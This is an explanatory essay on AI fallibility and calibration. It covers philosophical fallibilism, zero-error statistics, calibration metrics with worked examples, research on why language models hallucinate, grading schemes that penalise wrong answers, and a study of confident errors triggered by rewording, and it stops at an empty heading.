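# Whether an AI system can be infallible, and how well it can judge its own errors

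## What accuracy, infallibility and calibration mean

A person or machine is infallible in a domain if it cannot be wrong there. Theologians have claimed infallibility for scriptures, prophets and popes, and philosophers have long argued over whether any human belief is infallible. The question has become practical with artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. They answer questions on medicine, law and mathematics, often for people who can't easily check the answers. How often the system is wrong matters to these people, and so does whether its wrong answers look different from its right ones, since an error does less damage when it comes with a warning.

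A system's accuracy is the share of its answers that are correct, and a system is infallible only if it cannot give a wrong answer. Suppose that a pharmacist asks a language model 500 questions about drug doses, checks every answer and finds them all right. The model's accuracy on those questions is 100%. This record supports the claim that the model gets fewer than one dose in a hundred wrong, but does not establish it, because the claim also covers questions that nobody has asked yet. Only the claim that the model cannot get a dose wrong is a claim of infallibility. A system could run for years without an error and still be fallible, just as a driver who has never had an accident could still have one.

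### Knowing something while able to be wrong

Infallibilism about knowledge is the view that a person knows something only if her grounds for it exclude every possibility of error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines fallibilism as the thesis that no belief can have conclusive rational support. If both views are true, nobody knows anything. Most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) avoid that result by accepting fallibilism and rejecting infallibilism about knowledge. They hold that a true belief can be knowledge if its support is good enough, even though a false belief could have had the same support. For example, a student who worked hard, felt confident in the exam and has always had good marks may know that she passed, even though another student with the same evidence may have failed.

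Infallibilists, who are a minority today, can argue from how people talk. "I know that it's raining, but I could be mistaken" sounds wrong, and one explanation is that knowing excludes being mistaken. The usual reply is that a sentence can be odd to say and still be true. The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave the example "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true of someone who has not looked out of the window, but nobody can sensibly say the sentence. The reply seems adequate as a defence of fallible knowledge, but it is little help to someone still trying to find out whether a belief is true, such as a person reading an AI system's answer. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an inquirer with inconclusive evidence can conclude only that she has knowledge *if* her belief is true, which was her original question.

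Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "fallibilism" in the nineteenth century, based the doctrine on the nature of sampling. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he argued that all positive reasoning judges a whole collection by the proportion found in a sample, and that the unsampled part may be utterly unlike the sample. He extended his doubt to arithmetic, arguing that a rich man should not stake his entire fortune against one cent on twice two being four. The man might be under hypnosis or temporarily insane, and anyone who kept making such bets would lose before very many millions of them. Peirce thought no scientific truth deserved odds longer than about a million million to one. He did not mean that twice two is probably something other than four, and he left open whether people can have sure knowledge of things they have made up themselves, in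 which he included the number system.

In *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, a lecture printed in the British Academy's proceedings (1961), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that the idea of error implies an objective truth that one can fall short of. He therefore saw fallibility as a reason to look for one's own mistakes rather than a cause for pessimism. He also argued that a statement's origin cannot settle whether it is true, since anyone can make a factual mistake, even about their own age. The same holds for a highly accurate machine. Its record is a good reason to believe its next answer, but does not determine whether that answer is true.

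In mathematics, "fallible" cannot simply mean "possibly false", because the belief that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be false, and nobody could then hold it fallibly. Yet a pupil may have learned it by rote from a teacher who got most other sums wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore attributes fallibility to the process that produced the belief, which could have produced a false one even if it did not this time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) gives a numerical example. If a process has yielded true beliefs 90% of the time, then on a simple reliability theory the next belief it produces has a 90% probability of being true, even if that belief is a theorem that someone deduced correctly from necessary truths. Similarly, a program that writes proofs and gets 90% of them right is fallible about every proof, even the correct ones.

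### What a record without errors supports

A single error refutes a claim of infallibility. In the standard illustration, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a true report of one black swan disproves "all swans are white", but no number of white swans proves it. The draft chapter *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) extends this limit on proof to other contingent claims (those whose truth could have been otherwise). If such claims can be established only through experience, and support from experience always leaves some chance that a claim is false, then the most anyone can show is that the claim is very unlikely to be false.

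How unlikely depends on the number of checks. Let p be a system's true error rate and suppose that n independent answers, drawn from the kind of question that matters, all turn out to be right. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives **p ≈ 3/n**. If the true error rate were higher than this, the chance of a clean record would be less than one in twenty. The pharmacist's 500 answers support an error rate below 0.6%. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks, and a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million. The bound is above zero for every finite n.

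Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. People tend to quote 3/n as an estimate of the risk, but it is an upper bound. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, consider a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and sees no harm in six months. The upper bound on the risk is 3%, but the most likely risk is much lower. They propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, which here gives 0.4%. They add that 3/n works only from about 30 observations upwards, and that multiplying several such bounds together makes the result even more pessimistic.

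Other methods give different best estimates. Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula, which initially assumes that every error rate is equally likely, puts the chance of an error on the next answer at 1/(n + 2) after n clean answers. After 3,000 clean answers that is 1 in 3,002, about two and a half times the 1 in 7,500 given by the formula of Quigley and colleagues. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating what one knew about the rate before the first check, combining it with the record, and reporting the whole range of uncertainty that results. For an AI system, that prior knowledge might include its predecessor's error rate on the same task, but no reasonable choice of method or prior brings the estimate to zero.

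The calculation also rests on assumptions that are harder to meet with software than with swans. The checked questions have to resemble the later ones, which was Peirce's worry about the unsampled part. The system has to stay the same, so earlier checks don't count for a new version. The checker also has to notice the errors. Popper came to hold that even the report of a black swan is open to revision, and so is an answer key. If a checker catches only 80% of wrong answers, 3,000 checks that find no errors support an error rate below 1 in 800 rather than 1 in 1,000.

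A tester can avoid the bound by checking every case, if the domain is small and the system always gives the same answer to the same question. A program that multiplies two single digits can be asked only 100 questions, so checking them all leaves no untested case where an error could remain, provided that the hardware works and the checking was sound. No one could check every question in ordinary language, because there are too many to list.

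### Measuring confidence

A clean record cannot show that a system is unable to err, so it matters how well the system separates its likely errors from its other answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes psychological certainty, which is being fully convinced, from epistemic certainty, which is having the best possible standing for a belief. Either can occur without the other. A language model's confident tone corresponds at most to psychological certainty. Users need to know how that tone, or a number in its place, relates to whether the answer is right.

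A model's stated confidence is the probability of being right that it reports in words or figures. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(answer is correct | stated confidence = c) = c

so that of 200 answers at 90%, about 180 are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the size of the numbers.

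If a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets four right, then gives five at 50% confidence and gets two right, its accuracy is 6 out of 10.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the answers into bands of confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bands:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

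Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. The gap is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 in the upper band and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the lower band. Each band holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.10.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

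AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer is higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the other 10 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

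**The Brier score** is the mean squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The four right answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the wrong answer at 90% contributes 0.81, and the five answers at 50% contribute 0.25 each. Dividing the total of 2.10 by the ten answers gives a score of 0.21, where lower is better. A model with no information can score 0.25 by always stating 50%.

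The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, which is how well the confidence levels separate easy questions from hard ones. It equals a miscalibration term, minus a discrimination term, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the ten answers, the miscalibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within the bands, which is 0.01. The discrimination term is the average squared difference between each band's accuracy and the overall 60%, which is 0.04. The remaining term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21.

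Ten answers are far too few to judge a real system. If a perfectly calibrated model gave five answers at 90% confidence, it would get at least one wrong about 41% of the time, so the gap in the upper band could easily be due to chance.

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to discriminate between its right and wrong answers, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its stated confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. A second model, also right on 70% of questions, states 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. Its AUROC is 1, and a user who has learned to distrust anything below 97% would catch every error. But it is badly calibrated. With all answers in one band, its average confidence is 97.8% against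 an accuracy of 70%, which gives an ECE of about 0.28. The first model has the better Brier score, at 0.21 against 0.27.

The second model is better for most purposes. Someone with a few hundred checked answers can fix its calibration by replacing its 99% and 95% with the accuracy measured at each level. The first model gives every answer the same confidence, so relabelling can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE alone is therefore a weak guide to whether a system's confidence is useful. It also depends on where the analyst draws the bands, since overconfidence and underconfidence within a band cancel out.

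### One hundred thousand answers

A well-calibrated system can still make confident errors, meaning wrong answers that it gives with high confidence and no expression of doubt. For example, a perfectly calibrated system might give 100,000 answers, with 90,000 at 99.9% confidence, 9,000 at 95% and 1,000 at 60%. The third column of the table shows how many errors to expect from this system. The fourth shows how many to expect if the answers given at 99.9% confidence are really right only 99% of the time.

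| Stated confidence | Answers | Errors, perfect calibration | Errors, top group right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90,000 | 90 | 900 |
| 95% | 9,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| All | 100,000 | 940 | 1,750 |

The calibrated system makes 940 errors, including 90 among the 90,000 answers it gives with a stated confidence of 99.9%. That is the number of errors expected at that confidence. A user could have the system abstain (decline to answer) whenever its confidence is below 99.9%. This would prevent 850 errors, but it would also withhold 10,000 answers, most of which were right. The other 90 errors would remain because they have the same stated confidence as the 89,910 correct answers.

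One confident error does not prove miscalibration. If a system is perfectly calibrated, anyone who checks 1,000 of the answers it gave with 99.9% confidence has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake. Five or more mistakes would suggest miscalibration, because the chance of a calibrated system making that many is below 1 in 200. A single error does prove miscalibration if the stated confidence was exactly 100%, because the system was in effect claiming to be infallible on that question.

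In the overconfident version, accuracy in the most confident group falls from 99.9% to 99%, which multiplies the errors there by ten. More than half of all errors are now among the answers a user would be least inclined to check. Yet overall accuracy falls only from 99.06% to 98.25%. The ECE rises from zero to 0.0081, less than one percentage point, which most readers of a results table would take for excellent calibration. The AUROC is more sensitive in this case, dropping from 0.92 to 0.71, because many wrong answers now share the top score with right ones. Tests of current models often find overconfidence, so the fourth column is worth remembering when a developer quotes a low average calibration error.

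The rule of three helps to tell the two versions apart. If about 300 checks within the top group find no errors, the 95% upper bound on that group's error rate is 1%, which is just low enough to make the overconfident version implausible. Confirming 99.9% accuracy would take about 3,000 checks with no errors.

### Where a language model could give a warning

Stated confidence is only one place to look for signs of error, and the others depend on how a language model produces an answer. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the text so far and passes it through a long series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These numbers are the model's hidden states. From the final ones the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

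P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three continuations are possible: Canberra with a score of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so a model asked the same question many times will name the wrong city about a third of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra's probability rises to about 87%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the software picks Canberra every time. This consistency comes from the temperature setting, and if Sydney had the highest score, a low temperature would make the model consistently wrong.

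An internal warning is any measurable sign inside the model that separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Token probabilities are the easiest candidate to obtain, and the 67% for Canberra in the example is a fair sign of doubt. But they also depend on wording, so a model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "the city of Canberra" without any uncertainty about the capital. Length matters too, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 97% each give about 54%.

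Repeated sampling deals with part of this problem. A researcher asks a model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how much they agree, which is called output consistency. Answers that name many different cities suggest that the model has little information about the right one.

The hidden states may hold information that never reaches the output. Researchers look for it by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the hidden states to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden states by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. It learns the weights from questions whose answers the researchers have already checked, so it can come to rely on a question's topic or difficulty rather than on signs of the error itself. A fair test has to use questions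 unlike the ones it learned from.

When a model writes "I am 95% sure", it samples those tokens as it would any others, and the figure need not match the token probabilities of the answer or a probe's reading of the hidden states. Each of these signals can be scored with the measures above, AUROC in particular. All of them could fail on the same question. If training has led a model to associate a question strongly with a false answer, the token probabilities will be high, repeated samples will agree, and the hidden states may look much as they do when the model is right.

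## A person's birthday: why some errors are hard to train away

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source language model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply with a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

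Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Repeated sampling would have exposed the problem here, since the three dates disagree. But it is odd that the model gave a date at all, because it did not have the information and its instructions allowed it to leave the question unanswered. Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, trace the behaviour to the statistics of a model's initial training and to how developers grade models afterwards.

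### From judging answers to writing them

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, software adjusts the model so that the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text match a huge body of writing as closely as possible. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant, often by rewarding the kinds of answers people prefer. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on base models' errors that holds even if the training text contains no false statements.

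The proof links writing an answer to judging one. Imagine a test in which half of the entries are valid answers from the training text and half are errors picked uniformly at random, and the task is to say which are which. Any base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every string of text. It only has to mark a string as valid when that probability is above some cutoff. A base model that hardly ever wrote errors would do well on the test, so if nobody could do well on it, a base model that fits its training text must write errors. The exact relation is

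**err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ**

- err is the probability that the model's output is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the "Is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong, using a cutoff of 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous strings. When the model is answering questions, |V| is the largest number of valid answers that any question has and |E| is the smallest number of wrong ones.
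- δ is a calibration term. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all strings above the cutoff and the total probability of those same strings in the distribution that the training text came from.

Suppose that a model has to answer every question about a birthday with a date. For 80% of the questions it has learned the right date perfectly. The other 20% concern people whose birthdays were missing from its training text, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 wrong dates, which puts the cutoff at 1/364, and the 1/365 that the model gives to each date for an unfamiliar person falls just below it. On the test, the model therefore makes no mistakes about familiar people, but marks every date for an unfamiliar person as an error, including the true one. True dates of unfamiliar people make up half of 20% of the test, so err_iiv is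 0.10. The only strings above the cutoff are the dates it has learned, and it gives them the same 80% as the training distribution does, so δ is zero. This gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is almost exact here.

The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes valid answers with errors. At least |E| wrong dates share half of the test, so each wrong date to which the model gives a probability above the cutoff of 1/|E| adds at most 1/(2|E|) to the rate of mistakes on the test. The model writes that date with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. The model can also make mistakes on the test by giving a valid string too low a probability. If valid strings below the cutoff make up 20% of the training distribution, a model with a δ of zero also places 20% of its probability below the cutoff.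 Few strings are valid, and those below the cutoff get at most 1/|E| each, so nearly all of that 20% goes to errors.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If the model gave the strings above the cutoff too little probability in total, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the loss. If the model is flexible enough to allow such a simple change, pretraining should already have made it. Post-training has other aims, and GPT-4, for example, was less well calibrated afterwards.

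Calibration here compares how much is asserted in the model's output with how much is asserted in its training text. Unlike the calibration described earlier, which compares stated confidence with accuracy, it doesn't involve asking the model how sure it is.

### Facts that appear once

Training can remove errors that follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. This method works for any word. Birthdays follow no rule, so a model could learn a million people's birthdays without getting any better at predicting Kalai's.

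The number of such gaps depends on how much the training text leaves out, which can be estimated from the text itself using a method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, 50 of which belong to species she has recorded only once. Having so many species with a single sighting suggests that there are many others she has not yet seen. Turing's method estimates a 5% chance, or 50 in 1,000, that the next bird she records will belong to a new species.

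Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first applied the method to language models. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that makes up whole posts like this will almost always write something false. They proved that a calibrated base model must hallucinate on such arbitrary facts at a rate not far below the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If half of the posts about people's lunches appear once, about half of the model's statements about lunches should be false.

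The paper from 2025 extends this result to models that respond to questions and can say "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

**err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

N is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. The 2 is there because each question now has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% if δ is zero. The sampling term, 0.015 here, rises to about 0.90 with only 10,000 examples, which makes the bound negative, so it no longer sets a minimum error rate.

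Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated procedure that memorises every answer in the training data, including those that appear once, and guesses only where it has seen no answer. Its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, so the theorem does not imply that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. The singleton rate indicates how much is missing from the training data, and errors on facts that a model has learned need another explanation.

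Models also invent references. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting legal research with made-up cases. But publications usually appear in many places, such as other papers' references and their authors' websites, so their theorem gives no reason for a model to invent references. They suggest that a model may do so because it is too small to store everything. They see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic either.

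*Innovation: An Almost Characterization of Hallucination* (2026) points out a limit in Kalai and Vempala's framework, which counts a statement as a fact only if the source of the training documents could produce it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. This objection applies less to the newer bound, which works for any division of plausible strings into valid and erroneous ones, but someone still has to decide which strings are valid. The bound also assumes flawless training text. Real text contains errors that models may copy, so the authors expect actual error rates to be higher.

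### Turing on infallible machines

Turing also discussed infallibility in a February 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Near the end he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was replying to an objection from mathematical logic, as the full text shows (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004, edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland).

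In 1936 Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church showed that there are precisely stated mathematical problems that no computing machine can solve. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort all formulas into provable and unprovable ones. A machine can check every possible proof in order and report "provable" if it finds one for the formula. That report will never be wrong, but if the formula has no proof, the search may go on forever, and no general test shows when to stop.

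The objection was that a machine built for this job must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and eventually reach a decision. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Its designers could let it occasionally give a wrong answer instead of none. He said that mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and that people readily give them another chance. He added that several theorems come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but that they leave open how much intelligence a machine could show if nobody claimed it was infallible.

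In Turing's argument, an infallible machine must sometimes give no answer. The theorems show that a machine for such a problem must either leave some questions unanswered or get some wrong. Turing added the claim that leaving questions unanswered shows a lack of intelligence. That claim is plausible for a mathematician, whose work consists largely of trying things that may fail, but less plausible for a reference book, which nobody faults for covering only its subject.

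### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a conclusion that sounds much stronger. They treat a language model as a program that returns an output for every input. Their "ground truth" is any computable function that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. A model hallucinates with respect to that function if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

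Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models, numbered from 0, with a separate entry for each stage of each model's training. All possible inputs are numbered in the same way. The correct output for input 0 is then defined to differ from model 0's output, the correct output for input 1 to differ from model 1's, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the correct output for each input must also differ from the outputs of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

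Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is some computable function that it fails to reproduce. The function depends on the model, or on the list of models. By the same reasoning, a calculator that adds correctly "hallucinates", because some function gives 12 for 3 + 8. But for any single computable function, a program that computes it gets every answer right. Xu and colleagues apply their theorem to real systems by saying that their formal world is part of the real one. That step seems too quick, because users need a model to be right under only one set of truths, not every conceivable one.

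They have better support from problems whose answers don't depend on the model. For example, listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2ⁿ steps, which is more than a million billion for n = 50. Any model whose computing time grows only as a fixed power of the input's length must fail once n is large enough. And no program can decide correctly in every case whether one statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some") follows from another. A system must therefore leave some of these questions unanswered or get some wrong, the choice between silence and error that Turing described. But birthdays are not hard to compute, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems a model can compute. They also exempt models that consult databases or other outside tools, since these supply information beyond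 the training examples.

Even infinitely many errors may be rare in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues this, and the diagonal construction is compatible with it. The construction guarantees errors by the kth model on the list only from input k onwards. If input k lies beyond any question that people will ever type, the theorem sets no minimum for the error rate they will experience.

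### Zero errors through silence

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable for every system, and describe one that never hallucinates. It answers a limited list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, from a database, uses a calculator for sums like 3 + 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues likewise concede that a model that never answers does not hallucinate, so neither paper shows that every AI must err.

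Such a system is compatible with the bound because its δ is large. In the birthday example, suppose the model says "I don't know" to the 20% of questions about unfamiliar people, which brings its error rate to zero. All of the model's probability is now on strings above the cutoff. Those strings have a probability of only 80% in the training distribution, where people state the missing birthdays instead of saying "I don't know". So δ is 0.20, which cancels the 0.20 from the test and leaves no minimum error rate. The model is miscalibrated only in the sense that it asserts less than its training text does, and its stated confidence could still match its accuracy perfectly.

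The model gives up almost no right answers by saying "I don't know" here, because nearly all its guesses were wrong. A system loses more right answers when it can't tell them from its errors as reliably. If the most error-prone group of answers it can identify is still 95% right, it has to withhold 19 right answers to prevent each error. The database with a calculator avoids this problem because it answers only a fixed list of questions, but most of what people ask a language model, from summarising a letter to explaining a diagnosis, lies outside any list drawn up in advance. Withholding an answer can also do harm even though it gives no false information, as when a nurse needs the dose of an antidote and the system replies "I don't know".

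The guarantee also depends on the list being correct and staying correct. An entry for the current prime minister, for example, can become false overnight. The software also has to match each question to the right entry, and the memory and processor have to work. If all these conditions hold, the design cannot give a wrong answer, so it is infallible on its list, but a physical machine running it can still fail.

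### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where the base model would guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most of them award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess may be right but a blank always scores zero. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

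Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 out of 100 questions. The cautious model responds "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The guessing model attempts them, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. A developer who chooses by score will choose the guessing model, even though it makes 24 more errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, covering subjects from graduate-level science to software repair, to see how common such grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so "I don't know" could score lower than a fabrication. The researchers therefore doubt that adding a few hallucination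 tests would change much while the best-known tests reward guessing. Giving models a search engine reduces hallucinations, but when the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026. They argue that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models and that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing.

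### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to take points away for errors and to state the rule in the question. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a threshold such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If c is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

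c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −ct leaves c > t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if c = 60% | If c = 80% | If c = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
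| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which appears to be a mistake, since its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.

The rule reverses the ranking of the two models in the earlier example. At t = 0.5 the cautious model still scores 70, while the guessing model drops to 76 − 24 = 52. At t = 0.75 the guessing model scores 4, and at t = 0.9 it scores −140.

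India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine have used penalties of this kind, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and hallucination researchers have studied them. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to established benchmarks rather than specialised ones, and to state the threshold in the question. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers more often may score best under a mild penalty and one that answers less often under a severe penalty, so developers have no agreed target. With the threshold in the question, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the accuracy and error rates, without asking the model to give its confidence as a number.

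Kalai and colleagues accept that any fixed threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty for an error would reflect the harm it causes, but that harm varies with the setting, such as a pub quiz or a medical prescription. The scheme also penalises all errors equally, so a birthday off by one day loses as many points as one off by six months, and a long biography with one false detail may count as wrong. A hedged answer such as "some time in autumn" doesn't fit easily into the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know".

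The rule would not make a model infallible either, since even a perfectly calibrated model will get some of its answers above the threshold wrong. Raising the threshold t to 0.999 raises the penalty for a wrong answer to 999 points. As t approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, until only an answer that is certain to be right is worth giving.

More basically, the model needs a good estimate of c. Someone asked for a stranger's birthday can easily tell that they don't know it. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 95% when the true chance is 50% will still answer at t = 0.9 and lose four points per question on average. The penalty gives developers a reason to train away this overconfidence, but they can succeed only if something in the model distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones.

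## Correct answers that turn wrong after a trivial change of wording

Concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off hydrogen chloride, a choking gas. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, repeatedly answered a question about this correctly. When researchers added a few friendly sentences about a school project before the question, the model gave the wrong answer, "hydrogen gas", with a probability of 98%.

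In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) searched for errors of this kind. Many methods for catching hallucinations assume that a model shows some uncertainty when it makes things up. Kalai's birthday fits that assumption, since three attempts produced three different dates. The researchers asked whether a model can also be highly certain of a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one.

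### Checking that a model has the answer

They took their questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public collections of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Before each question, they showed the model three other questions with their answers as a pattern to follow. They then collected six answers, one by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the answer as known if all six matched the answer key exactly.

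Next, the researchers put one of two short texts in front of the same question. In the "child" text, someone working on a big school project finds parts of it hard and asks for help. The "Alice-Bob" text describes two students taking a difficult test that they only need to pass, and it contains deliberate spelling mistakes such as "guss". Each text came with a single solved example. If the model's greedy answer was now wrong, they counted it as an error on a question the model could answer. They then discarded synonyms, near-identical spellings and other doubtful cases, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

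The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each as a base model and in a version trained to follow instructions, plus a larger Gemma 2. They have 7 to 27 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. All are open models, which anyone can download, so the researchers could read the token probabilities directly.

With the added text, the models still gave right answers to most of the questions they knew. When the child text came before TriviaQA questions, the base version of Llama gave 17,180 right answers and 643 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.6%. The instruction-tuned Mistral did much worse on Natural Questions with the Alice-Bob text, giving wrong answers to about 18% of the questions it knew.

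The six-answer test is a lenient way to label an answer "known". The model in the Canberra example would pass it about half the time, even though it gave the right city a probability of only 67% at a temperature of 1. The added text was also not the only change, because the number of solved examples fell from three to one. These weaknesses may explain why some known answers turned wrong, but not why a model would be nearly certain of the wrong answer.

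### How certain the wrong answers were

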